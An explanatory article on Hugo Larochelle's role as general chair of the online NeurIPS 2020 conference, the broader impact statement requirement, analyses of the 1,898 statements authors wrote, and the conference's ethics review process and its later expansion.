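# Hugo Larochelle, NeurIPS 2020 and the broader impact statement

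## Hugo Larochelle's role and the first online NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest annual meetings for research in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. It was founded in 1987, and its fortieth edition opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, whereas other scientists would use journals, so a rule that NeurIPS adopts for its authors affects a large part of the field within months.

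NeurIPS met online for the first time in December 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Canadian computer scientist Hugo Larochelle was general chair. That year the organisers also began to require every paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on the positive and negative social consequences of the work, and they sent some papers to separate ethics reviewers.

Larochelle works on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He studied under Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal and then under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, and co-founded the startup Whetlab, which Twitter bought in 2015. Google later recruited him to lead its Google Brain team in Montreal, the job he held in 2020. His teams there worked on subjects ranging from birdsong to the navigation of internet balloons, according to Hemmadi (2025). Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded,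 made him its scientific director on 2 September 2025 (Mila, 2025). Mila's *Hugo Larochelle* lists among his research contributions denoising autoencoders, networks that learn by reconstructing clean data from corrupted copies, and early neural autoregressive models, the family that includes today's text generators.

### Who runs the conference, and how a paper moves through it

The general chair is responsible for the whole of one year's conference, including workshops, social events and the sponsors' exhibition. Program chairs run the paper reviewing and make the final acceptance decisions. In its press release for the 2020 meeting, NeurIPS (2020) named Marc'Aurelio Ranzato of Facebook AI Research as program chair, and Raia Hadsell of DeepMind, Maria-Florina Balcan of Carnegie Mellon University and Hsuan-Tien Lin of National Taiwan University as co-chairs. NeurIPS also listed Iason Gabriel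 of DeepMind as an ethics advisor on the organising committee.

The program chairs oversaw a much larger group of senior area chairs, area chairs and reviewers. NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020) gave each area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends decisions, around 20 submissions. With 9,467 submissions, that implies roughly 470 area chairs. Each senior area chair supervised about seven area chairs, and each reviewer read four to six papers.

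Authors registered an abstract by 27 May 2020 and uploaded the full paper by 5 June. Area chairs then had two weeks to nominate papers for early desk rejection (rejection without a full review), and senior area chairs checked the nominations. The organisers introduced this step in 2020 to cope with the growing number of submissions. Reviewers wrote their reviews in July, without knowing who the authors were, and authors had a week in August to submit a one-page reply. After the reviewers discussed each paper, the area chair wrote a meta-review explaining the recommended decision. Senior area chairs and program chairs made the final decisions in September, and authors received them on 25 September.

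Successful authors then prepared a camera-ready, or final, version by 22 October. They could still make small corrections for a short time after the conference, and VentureBeat gave January as the month for final versions. The general chair has no step in this sequence.

Yuan (2020) reported in *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* that, by the program chairs' count, 12,115 abstracts led to 9,467 full papers, 38 percent more than in 2019. Of these, 184 were either withdrawn by their authors or removed by the organisers for breaking the submission rules. Desk rejection removed another 11 percent, which left 8,186 papers for the reviewers. The October list of accepted papers had 1,903 entries, but by December the official count was 1,898, or one submission in five.

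The firmest evidence of Larochelle's part in the ethics rules is his signature on NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), which set out what authors had to submit. His name comes at the end, after those of the four program chairs. The organisers announced eight "significant changes" in it. The impact statement is the fifth, between requirements to declare earlier rejections and to disclose funding. The organisers also warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

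By signing, Larochelle took joint responsibility for all of this. The signature does not show who proposed or drafted the rules, but there is some reason to think it was the program chairs, since the rules concern papers. NeurIPS has explained how it divides such work only for a later year. Its board appointed the senior program chair for 2026, who then assembled the program chair team, while the general chairs put together the rest of the committee (NeurIPS, 2026). If the 2020 committee was formed in a similar way, the general chair was less involved in the paper rules than his title suggests.

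### From Vancouver to Gather.town

The organisers had planned to hold the conference in Vancouver, where it was also held in 2019. Under the heading "NeurIPS @ Vancouver", an early version of the conference page listed a paper deadline of 12 May, more than three weeks before the final deadline. The conference dates, 6 to 12 December, did not change.

In June the organisers gave up on a physical meeting. Their announcement, which the research community site CPS-VO reposted as *NeurIPS 2020* (2020), explained the decision and listed their worries about meeting online. Attendees would be in every time zone, some would have poor internet connections, and some lived in places that block common apps. The organisers also expected people to miss the chance encounters that draw many of them to conferences. They recruited two online experience chairs, Y-Lan Boureau of Facebook and Hendrik Strobelt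 of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and borrowed from two sister conferences, ICLR and ICML, which had gone online earlier in the year.

The organisers ran the conference nearly around the clock to accommodate different time zones. The main programme had seven six-hour sessions, each starting at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. Pacific time, and NeurIPS (2020) told visitors to the conference site that something would be happening at almost any hour. For the same reason, the organisers increased the number of tutorials, which are introductory lectures on a research area, from 9 to 16.

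Speakers recorded most talks in advance. For each oral presentation, the organisers streamed a 12-minute recording and then gave the authors three minutes to answer questions live. Shorter "spotlight" talks ran in batches of four, with ten minutes of joint questions after each batch. Recording reduced the risk of technical failure and let people watch when it suited them.

Poster sessions were harder to move online. At a physical conference, authors stand beside a printed summary of their work and talk to whoever walks up, with hundreds of these conversations going on at once. VentureBeat reported that organisers had learned that the video-call program Zoom worked badly for this. NeurIPS instead used Gather.town, a service in which each person steers a small figure around a two-dimensional map and can talk by video with those nearby. The organisers built "Poster Towns" with about 16 papers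 each, grouped by roughly similar themes. Once more than four or five people had gathered at a poster, the conversation moved to a Zoom call, because the map could not handle that much video smoothly.

Anybody could watch the keynotes, orals, spotlights and tutorials without registering, and could join meetups, local gatherings that people organised around the recordings. Only registered attendees could use the poster towns and the text chat, for which NeurIPS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) recommended ten megabits of inbound bandwidth. The conference offered data grants to pay for internet access for people who could not afford such a connection. It arranged the grants with its affinity groups, such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and had not done so with all of those groups before.

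When the conference opened, Larochelle spoke of more than 20,000 registered attendees. NeurIPS (2020) counted 22,011 participants in its fact sheet, up from 13,000 in Vancouver the year before and 1,354 in 2010. Attending online required no flight, hotel or visa, so the 2020 figure is not directly comparable with earlier ones as a measure of interest in the field. Attendance had already grown by half between 2018 and 2019, when people still had to travel.

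During the week, organisers and attendees debated whether to keep an online option after the pandemic. Supporters said it would widen access and lower costs, which would also make the conference less dependent on corporate sponsors. One member of the organising committee warned that a mixed format could leave those who cannot travel with a second-class version. NeurIPS (2021) was virtual again because of the pandemic.

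### Larochelle's press statement

The communications chairs, Katherine Gorman and Michael Littman, wrote on the NeurIPS blog (2020) that vetted journalists could, for the first time, attend every part of the 2020 conference, including tutorials and workshops. They also said that NeurIPS had hired a public relations firm for the second year running to help it handle crises in which a policy error or a misunderstanding brings bad publicity.

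In his opening statement to the press, Larochelle (2020) divided the conference into four parts: the main programme of papers, the scientific events around it, the community events, and the "Expo" day, when sponsors present their own work. He emphasised the online format, calling the partnership with Gather.town a "key innovation", and mentioned the extra tutorials, the data grants and a special symposium on COVID-19. He thanked the sponsors for making the meeting possible.

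Larochelle did not mention the broader impact statement or the ethics review, but this is poor evidence of what he thought about them. He introduced the main programme in one sentence and told his listeners that Ranzato would cover it a few minutes later, and rules about papers belonged to Ranzato's part. Larochelle's remarks are good evidence that he regarded the event as his own job that week.

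### Google, Huawei and corporate influence

Days before the conference opened, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its Ethical AI team and a co-founder of Black in AI. The dispute began with a paper she co-wrote, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which describes the harms of large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, reported that the company had asked her to withdraw it. On 1 December she emailed colleagues to complain about the review of the paper and about slow progress on diversity. She said Google then fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said she had offered to resign.

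They disagreed about the paper as well. Dean told staff that it overlooked relevant research, including work on reducing bias, and that the authors had submitted it at short notice. In a public letter that VentureBeat summarised, the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change replied that Gebru's manager and a subject expert had approved the paper in September, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it. The group also said that the authors never had a chance to revise it, although its camera-ready deadline was more than a month away.

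An open letter supporting Gebru had more than 1,400 signatures by the morning of 4 December, nearly 600 of them from Google employees (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). By the middle of the month, it had more than 6,000.

The affair reached NeurIPS when some researchers announced that they would stop reviewing papers from Google. Kahn (2020) explained in *A.I. needs to get real* that they could no longer be sure the company's authors were free of conflicts of interest. *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?*, a post on machine learning researcher John Langford's blog, agreed that Google's conduct looked bad but opposed the boycott. It argued that the burden would fall on program chairs, who already struggle to find reviewers, and on Google researchers who had no part in the decision and in many cases supported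 Gebru at some risk to themselves. It also warned that the effect would be devastating if the whole community joined in, since so many of its members work for Google.

Larochelle was one of them. When VentureBeat asked him about the affair at the start of the conference, he commended Gebru for co-founding Black in AI and for her past work. He did not address a question about what the incident implied for corporate influence over academic research. This omission is stronger evidence of his opinion than the gap in his press statement, because a reporter had asked him about the issue, but it is still weak evidence. VentureBeat paraphrased his comment in one sentence and did not explain the omission, and an employee of one party to an ongoing dispute has obvious reasons for caution.

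Still, it was fair to ask a general chair the question. By one count that Yuan cited, Google had 169 papers at the conference, ahead of Stanford with 104. Three of the five people who signed the call for papers, Larochelle, Ranzato and Hadsell, worked for technology companies. One of the three best paper awards went to OpenAI for GPT-3, then the largest language model. Kahn noted that its developers acknowledged many of the problems Gebru's paper had raised, including racist and sexist bias and a large carbon footprint.

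A second controversy concerned Huawei, a platinum sponsor of NeurIPS. That same week *The Washington Post* reported, based on documents it had obtained, that Huawei had worked with another Chinese company, Megvii, on a face recognition system with a "Uighur alarm", a feature for identifying members of the mostly Muslim minority that China keeps under heavy surveillance. Huawei replied that this had been only a test and that the system had not been used in the real world.

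VentureBeat asked the conference how it weighed ethics when it chose sponsors. A spokesperson, not Larochelle, answered on the Friday that NeurIPS was forming a sponsorship committee to evaluate its criteria and "determine policies for vetting and accepting sponsors". The answer implied that NeurIPS had not yet written such policies, in the same year that every author had to consider who might be harmed by a paper. It also left open what would happen to Huawei's sponsorship.

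Huawei's participation in NeurIPS became an issue again in March 2026, this time over papers and because of US law. The conference published a rule against submissions from any entity under US sanctions, which would have excluded Huawei, as The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* noted. China's largest federation for technology professionals boycotted the conference in response. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS withdrew the rule within days, apologised, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers.

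## The broader impact statement: the rule and what authors wrote

The idea of the broader impact statement predates the rule by two years. In March 2018, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and eleven other computer scientists proposed changes to peer review on the blog of a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. NeurIPS later referred its authors to this proposal for motivation. In the reissued version, *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computing papers advertise the benefits of an invention and leave out the harm, as if medical researchers wrote about what a treatment cures and never about its side effects.

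Hecht and his co-authors wanted peer reviewers to insist that every paper discuss its "reasonable" impacts, good and bad, and support the discussion with references to research or reputable journalism. Authors could do this in a short section near the end. They suggested press coverage as a first test of what was reasonable. If the media had reported widely on a relevant harm, the authors should address it. A paper on a new blockchain system would have to mention energy use. The inventor of a device that lets disabled people manage without a human helper would have to consider the helper's job and the companionship the user might lose.

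Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should still publish a paper that seemed likely to do more harm than good, but that employers should count a record of such projects against a researcher in decisions on jobs and tenure. They were stricter about grant applications, because taxpayers would be paying for research that harmed them.

Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They answered that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. This shows that the objection is inconsistent, but it doesn't really address the difficulty of prediction, since vague promises and vague warnings are both easy to write. Hecht and colleagues also foresaw that some authors would paste in stock paragraphs, and judged even those better than no statement.

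### What NeurIPS required

The rule took up two sentences in the call for papers. Authors had to discuss the possible wider effects of their work, covering its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to address both good and bad outcomes. NeurIPS did not count the section toward the limit of eight content pages, so it took no space from their results.

The NeurIPS (2020) FAQ for authors said that those whose work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, could write that a discussion of broader impact was not applicable. The organisers supplied the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" for this purpose. For other authors, they gave a fill-in-the-blank paragraph covering a potential benefit, a possible negative consequence and the results of a system failure. They also linked to Hecht's text, a guide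 from the Centre for the Governance of AI and one example of a finished statement.

Reviewers had to say whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) let them answer yes, no or "only partially", and the organisers stated no consequence for a no. They promised in the FAQ not to reject any paper solely because of its statement, although the call allowed them to reject one on ethical grounds. NeurIPS had adopted Hecht's section but not his means of enforcing it, which was to have reviewers demand well-supported claims.

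The organisers gave conflicting accounts of when authors had to supply the statement. In February 2020 Michael Littman, one of the communications chairs, told VentureBeat (2020) that statements would appear only in camera-ready versions, so that reviewers would not learn who the authors were. In their final FAQ, last updated on 15 October, the organisers required the section at submission, for reviewers to read. Littman's reason better fits the separate disclosure of funding and competing interests. Authors added that disclosure only to accepted papers, and NeurIPS hid it from reviewers to keep authors anonymous, according to its *Funding Transparency Statement*. Littman may have confused the two, or the organisers may have changed their minds.

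About 9 percent of submissions had no broader impact statement, and the program chairs rejected none of them for that reason. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman quoted these figures from the chairs in her blog post *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020). The chairs said they would enforce the requirement strictly for camera-ready versions, so only accepted papers had to include a statement.

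### Early objections

Roger Grosse, a faculty member at the Vector Institute in Toronto, complained soon after the announcement that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues". He thought social impact should be left to researchers who specialise in it, and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish statements about their own effects on society.

Joe Redmon had co-created YOLO, a widely known system for detecting objects in images in real time, and then given up computer vision research because he worried about its uses. He replied that he used to believe science was apolitical, and argued that researchers would publish virtually no work on facial recognition if they took broader impact seriously.

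Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute at New York University, told VentureBeat that leaving the matter to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She said companies are so involved in the field that results reach the market very quickly, so authors need to think about how people will use their work. She called the rules a step in the right direction. She also said her own education had given her hardly any vocabulary for such questions, which she thought was why people were "freaking out a little bit".

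Redmon and Raji have a good answer to Grosse's claim that the subject belongs to specialists, but they do less to answer his worry about trivialisation. A researcher can be responsible for how a method is used and still write a poor paragraph about it, and Raji's remark about her education is a reason to expect this.

Hullman, who does not publish at NeurIPS, complained instead that the purpose of the statements was unclear. After reading the official documents and attending related workshops, she came away with four possible aims: to give researchers practice in ethical reflection, to make papers more balanced, to point authors towards research that might reduce harm, and to collect data on how researchers respond to an ethics prompt. She could not tell whether the organisers valued reflection for its own sake or wanted information that would help others decide which technologies to pursue.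 The difference matters to authors because being candid is risky only in the second case.

Hullman illustrated that risk with a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with a paper until the author frankly describes a danger in the impact statement. The reviewer may then flag the paper for ethics review, and the organisers may reject it without breaking their promise, since the statement was not the sole ground. An author who knows of a danger that reviewers are likely to miss is therefore slightly safer not mentioning it. Hullman had no evidence that anyone kept quiet for this reason, but her reading of the rules is sound.

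### The 1,898 statements

*AI Ethics Statements*, by Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), gives the fullest account of what authors wrote. They extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings and added each paper's subject area and the authors' institutions. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The example NeurIPS had linked to was 191 words long.

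The program chairs had reported a typical length of about 100 words at submission. The two sets of figures don't show whether authors expanded their statements after acceptance or accepted papers had longer ones from the start.

Ashurst and colleagues classified 185 papers, or 10 percent, as opt-outs, meaning that their statements said only that a discussion of broader impact did not apply. They assumed that any statement over 60 words was a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. Many were hard to classify. Some authors implied that the question did not apply to them but then named real-world applications, while others mentioned that their method "brings risk" without elaborating. The researchers marked 74 statements as ambiguous and, on balance, included 45 of these among the opt-outs.

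That leaves 140 clear cases. The opt-out rate would be 7.4 percent if none of the 74 ambiguous statements counted and 11.3 percent if all of them did. Both rates are consistent with "about one in ten", but neither includes opt-outs longer than 60 words.

The differences between subject areas were much larger than this uncertainty:

| Primary subject area | Papers | Opt-out rate | Mean length (words) |
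|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

The 1 percent in social aspects is a single paper. Theory and optimization papers made up a sixth of the conference but more than two fifths of the opt-outs. NeurIPS had told theorists that they could decline, so opting out was hardly evasion. More surprisingly, three quarters of the theory papers included some discussion of impact anyway.

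Statement length also varied across applied fields. Statements in natural language processing, which deals with text, averaged 340 words, compared with 166 in computer vision. One paper accounts for much of the gap, and without it the language average falls to 223. Statements in computer vision, which Redmon had left because of its dangers, were slightly shorter than the conference average.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had an exceptionally long statement, with 4,337 words that covered misuse, fairness and energy consumption in detail. The shortest statements were two words, "Not applicable", which also satisfied the rule. The GPT-3 team included people whose main contribution was analyzing these issues, which few research groups could match, so its statement shows what the format allowed more than what NeurIPS could expect from everyone.

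Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors wrote as readily about harms as about benefits. They counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. Synonyms of "strength" outnumbered those of "limitation" by 1.3 to 0.6. The researchers called this a crude proxy. For example, an author can describe a benefit by writing that a method could help hospitals, without using any word on the list. The counts suggest only that the statements leaned modestly towards benefits.

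Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed a sample of 300 statements by theme, and Ashurst's team summarised their results. Some authors left out negative consequences, some said there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. Authors mostly wrote about problems that machine learning researchers already study as technical problems. Bias came up in 24 percent of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21 percent, and privacy in 19 percent. The environment came up in 10 percent and labour in only 6 percent, although Hecht and his co-authors had listed the loss of jobs to automation among the first harms.

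Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, looked more closely at the reasoning in the statements from 35 preprints of accepted papers. Authors often shifted responsibility to others by saying that the effects would depend on users' motives or on engineers misapplying the algorithm. Others treated a technical advance as a social benefit in itself, or used the section as a sales pitch. Some wrote about "reliable" or "secure" systems without saying for whom. But some admitted that they could not foresee the effects of their work, and one paper's authors pointed out that their method might cause crowd workers to lose income from labelling data. Boyarskaya and colleagues gave no counts, so their examples don't show how common these habits were. Some authors may also have revised their statements before final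 publication.

### Time, incentives and guidance

A survey by two employees of Element AI, a Montreal company, gives some idea of how authors wrote their statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) had 50 respondents, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. The large majority of those 37 spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84 percent wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. Almost half found it easy. Among those who did not, some said their theoretical work was so far from any application that they could only speculate.

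More than three quarters of the submitters believed that the statement had not affected the decision on their paper. Nearly nine in ten were unsure how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate, yet 43 percent were confident that theirs was. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise because it made researchers reflect. The survey reached people through email lists, Slack channels and social media, and those with strong feelings about the rule were probably more likely to answer. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents. Authors who sought outside help appeared to have fewer rejections, but that could easily be chance.

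*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons to expect low effort. Researchers finish papers under heavy deadline pressure, so they spend their time on experiments, which may improve the chance of acceptance, rather than on the impact statement, which almost certainly will not. They also have reasons to write about harmless risks, particularly if they work for a company that could face legal or commercial trouble over serious ones. Ashurst's team found that 39 percent of the papers had at least one author from industry.

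Limited guidance made this worse. The organisers never explained precisely what the statements should achieve, and "broader impact" already had another meaning for many scientists. The US National Science Foundation uses the phrase for one of its two grant criteria, where it refers mainly to benefits. An author who had written grant applications could reasonably have assumed that the NeurIPS section was also for listing benefits. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 92 percent of respondents said examples would have helped most.

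Prunkl and colleagues drew on an earlier British experiment in which a research funder asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their projects. Very few applicants mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later told interviewers they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. The experiment is useful evidence because it found much the same pattern in another field and another decade.

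It does not prove that incentives and guidance caused the short statements at NeurIPS. Every author in 2020 faced the same rule, so there is no comparison group with better guidance or stronger incentives. Some statements may also be short because there was little to say. The social consequences of a tighter bound on an optimisation algorithm are hard to describe at any length, but this doesn't explain short statements in computer vision well.

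The people who studied the rule were also involved with it. Carolyn Ashurst co-wrote the guide that NeurIPS linked to, a paper with Prunkl, and the study that counted all 1,898 statements. According to Campbell (2021), in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, she also helped to organise the NeurIPS 2020 workshop where Abuhamad and Rheault and Boyarskaya's team presented their papers. Hecht sat on the workshop's panel on ethics in peer review. Ashurst and her colleagues published their data and code, so others can check the counts. Their more hopeful judgements, such as that a statement of over 60 words is a sign of reflection, deserve more caution.

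In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Hullman proposed getting around the weak incentives by having authors discuss impact in their review of related work and cite scholars who have studied the relevant harms. Authors already know how to summarise literature and expect reviewers to object when they miss something. Hecht had asked for supporting references in 2018. One commenter on Hullman's post predicted that authors would grab any critical paper they could find just before the deadline, and that everyone would end up copying the same few citations. That seems likely for some authors, though readers could at least look up the cited work.

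### Effects on research

Hecht and his co-authors also expected researchers to change the technologies they built. None of these studies can show whether that happened, because an impact statement contains only what an author was willing to write about a project, which isn't reliable evidence of what the author would have done without having to write one.

The timing made such changes unlikely in 2020. As Prunkl and colleagues pointed out, a university ethics board assesses a study before it starts, and a funder reads about expected impact before it pays. NeurIPS authors wrote their statements after finishing the research. Any effect would have come in their next project, if they expected to write another statement, but NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year.

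The commenter who disliked Hullman's citation idea suggested a proper test, which would let a random half of authors omit the statement and check a year later whether their work looked any less ethical. That outcome would be difficult to judge, but the evidence lacks this kind of comparison. Researchers would also have to look beyond published papers, because those would not include the work of someone who had stopped publishing. Redmon's decision to leave computer vision is the clearest case in this debate of ethical concern changing someone's research, and he made it before NeurIPS authors had written any statements.

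## Ethics review of submissions

NeurIPS required impact statements and also let reviewers object to the research itself. In the 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS reserved the right to reject a submission whose methods, applications or data "create or reinforce unfair bias" or have harm or injury as a primary purpose. These were examples, so a submission could also be rejected on other ethical grounds.

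### From a flag to a decision

The process began with the technical reviewers, who judged whether the impact statement was adequate and then answered a separate question on the review form about whether the submission raised potential ethical concerns. Those who answered yes had to briefly explain why. NeurIPS told them not to let this answer affect their score, so a reviewer could rate a paper highly and still flag it.

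The organisers sent a flagged paper to the ethics reviewers only if the area chair shared the concern and the technical reviews were strong. This saved work, because NeurIPS was going to reject most of the weaker papers anyway. But researchers who submitted a weak paper with an ethical problem got no specialist advice about it, and could submit the same work to another conference.

Iason Gabriel, the ethics advisor, chaired the process (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, 2021). A pool of 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness provided assessments. The original technical reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs were also involved in the decision. The program chairs did not mention the general chair in their account, and there is no evidence that Larochelle took part in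 rejecting any paper on ethical grounds.

Separate questions on the form helped the organisers keep their promise not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement. A reviewer could mark a statement as inadequate without starting an ethics review, which required a concern about the research. In practice, ethics review and impact statements overlapped, since NeurIPS accepted some papers only on condition that the authors thoroughly revised their statements. Authors who refused could have lost their acceptance over the statement, although the concern about their research would have come first.

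### The thirteen papers

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, quoted the program chairs' results in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Thirteen papers received ethics reviews. NeurIPS rejected four of them on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted seven. The chairs did not say what happened to the other two.

The four rejections were about 31 percent of the papers that received ethics review and 0.04 percent of all submissions. The higher rate covers a small group that reviewers and area chairs had already flagged, and one more rejection would have raised it by almost eight percentage points. The lower rate includes thousands of papers that NeurIPS rejected on technical grounds, which ethics review could not have changed. Since the four papers had strong technical reviews, it is more informative to compare them with the 1,898 papers in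 the proceedings. NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds for every 475 or so that it published.

For the seven conditional acceptances, the area chair had to check the camera-ready version before the decision became final. Some authors had to discuss risks, and ways of reducing them, more clearly in the impact statement. Others had to change the research, for example by removing a problematic dataset. Authors had less than four weeks between the decision and the camera-ready deadline, which is little time to replace a dataset and repeat the experiments.

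The program chairs called the ethics review a "successful and important addition". They praised the quality of the assessments and said area chairs had appreciated the extra feedback. These are good reasons to think the ethics reviewers handled the 13 papers well, but they don't show whether technical reviewers had flagged the right ones. The chairs were also judging a procedure they had introduced.

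### Objections

Pedro Domingos, a retired University of Washington professor who wrote the machine learning book *The Master Algorithm*, found the rejections "alarming". The technology news site GeekWire reported in December 2020 that he had asked on Twitter how NeurIPS would guard against ideological bias in ethics reviews. He also asked since when scientific conferences policed the ethics of technical papers.

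Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Accenture's work on responsible AI, replied that people like Domingos dismissed qualitative work because they lacked the skills for it. She argued that qualitative methods have their own rigour and that ethical assessments can be generalised. The leaders of Domingos's former department wrote that research with the potential for harm may still be valuable, but that no researcher should be excused from considering that harm. They thought the field should support trying different ways of dealing with it. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it "absolutely essential" to consider the ethical impact of research, though he found it hard to dispute what Domingos said about online attacks and intolerance of open debate.

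The quarrel soon spread to Gebru's departure from Google, the conference's former name and Domingos's use of the word "deranged". Little of it concerned ethics review. That month, Domingos (2020) wrote in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* that NeurIPS required most papers to include an impact statement and "to be subject to review by an ethics board". This greatly overstates the reach of the ethics review, which covered 13 papers, unless he meant only that any paper could be sent to the board.

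In a version of the article in The Spectator Australia, Domingos also complained that critics took his argument against politicisation as a denial that any ethical considerations are valid. He had a point, because Chowdhury gave a reason to think that ethical assessment can be rigorous, but no reason to think that these reviewers were free of political bias. Outsiders could not check the reviews for bias, because NeurIPS published them only for accepted papers.

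Fortnow made a similar point more carefully. He had proposed an ethics board for theoretical computer science in 2014, mainly to deal with plagiarism and disputes over credit, so he was not against the idea. He wrote that he could not tell what criteria NeurIPS had used to reject the four papers. He thought rejection could be legitimate if the authors had violated professional ethics or unknowingly based their results on biased data, but he saw a "fine line" between this and rejecting papers because of their findings or research questions.

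In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that the conference had lacked public guidelines on which practices or outcomes it would consider ethically relevant. They developed the new guidelines from a set that the organisers gave to ethics reviewers in 2020. Because that set was not public, authors could not read it before submitting their papers.

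The organisers of the workshop Campbell helped run noted a criticism closer to Grosse's, that AI researchers may lack the expertise to judge the effects of their work. This criticism supports more outside review, whereas Domingos wanted less.

### Guidelines and a larger process

The NeurIPS board asked Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who had become general chair for 2021, to form a committee to write the public guidelines. The committee included researchers in AI ethics and two legal scholars. Larochelle was not among the eight people who wrote the post introducing the guidelines. The first part of the guidelines covers potential harm to society, such as injury to living beings or serious environmental damage. The second covers research practice, including whether a dataset contains personal information or encodes bias.

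In 2021 NeurIPS assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, even those with weak technical reviews, because the organisers wanted the process to educate authors as well as filter papers. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, and 250 papers received at least one ethics review. The program chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds. They conditionally accepted eight others and eventually accepted all eight in full.

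The ethical rejection rate among reviewed papers fell from 31 percent in 2020 to 0.4 percent in 2021, mainly because many of the papers reviewed in 2021 were too weak to be accepted regardless of ethics. About 16 percent of the flagged papers that year, or roughly 42, were accepted. One ethical rejection alongside 42 acceptances is still a much lower rate than four out of 13, but the numbers are too small to show that standards had relaxed.

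The program chairs rejected that one paper because its authors could not realistically make the required changes before the camera-ready deadline. The program chairs of NAACL, a conference on language processing, ran into the same difficulty. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), they called ethics review highly valuable but very hard to do well. They concluded that a program committee "is not the best group" to check compliance with ethical standards, and wanted as much of the review as possible to happen before submission. Their objection is stronger than Domingos's because they supported the aim and had tried to carry it out.

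In 2021, whether a paper was flagged also depended heavily on who reviewed it. In 97 percent of flagged cases, only one reviewer had raised the concern. As part of a broader experiment, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Late in the process, the program chairs searched submissions for keywords and found papers that nobody had flagged, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

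Ethics reviewers were only somewhat more consistent. Judging by the percentages in Bengio and colleagues' retrospective, two ethics reviewers disagreed about whether an issue existed in roughly a quarter of the papers they both read. Random answers at the same overall rates would have produced disagreement in about half. In about 35 percent of cases, they disagreed on whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue, compared with about 46 percent expected by chance. These figures support the worry that an ethics review depends heavily on the reviewer, though they are not evidence of ideological bias.

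### Flags from 2022 to 2026

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Flag rate | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | — | — | 22 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.37% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.77% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.48% | 377 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | — | — | 641 |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 include the separate datasets and benchmarks track, while the other submission totals cover only the main track. The 13 papers from 2020 do not belong in the table's third column because they are the ones that received ethics reviews. Technical reviewers probably flagged more than 13 that year.

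Reviewers can flag far more papers than receive a full ethics review. At the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the ethics chairs decided that 75 needed a full review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). The committee recommended rejecting four, about 5 percent of the 75 and 1 percent of the 391.

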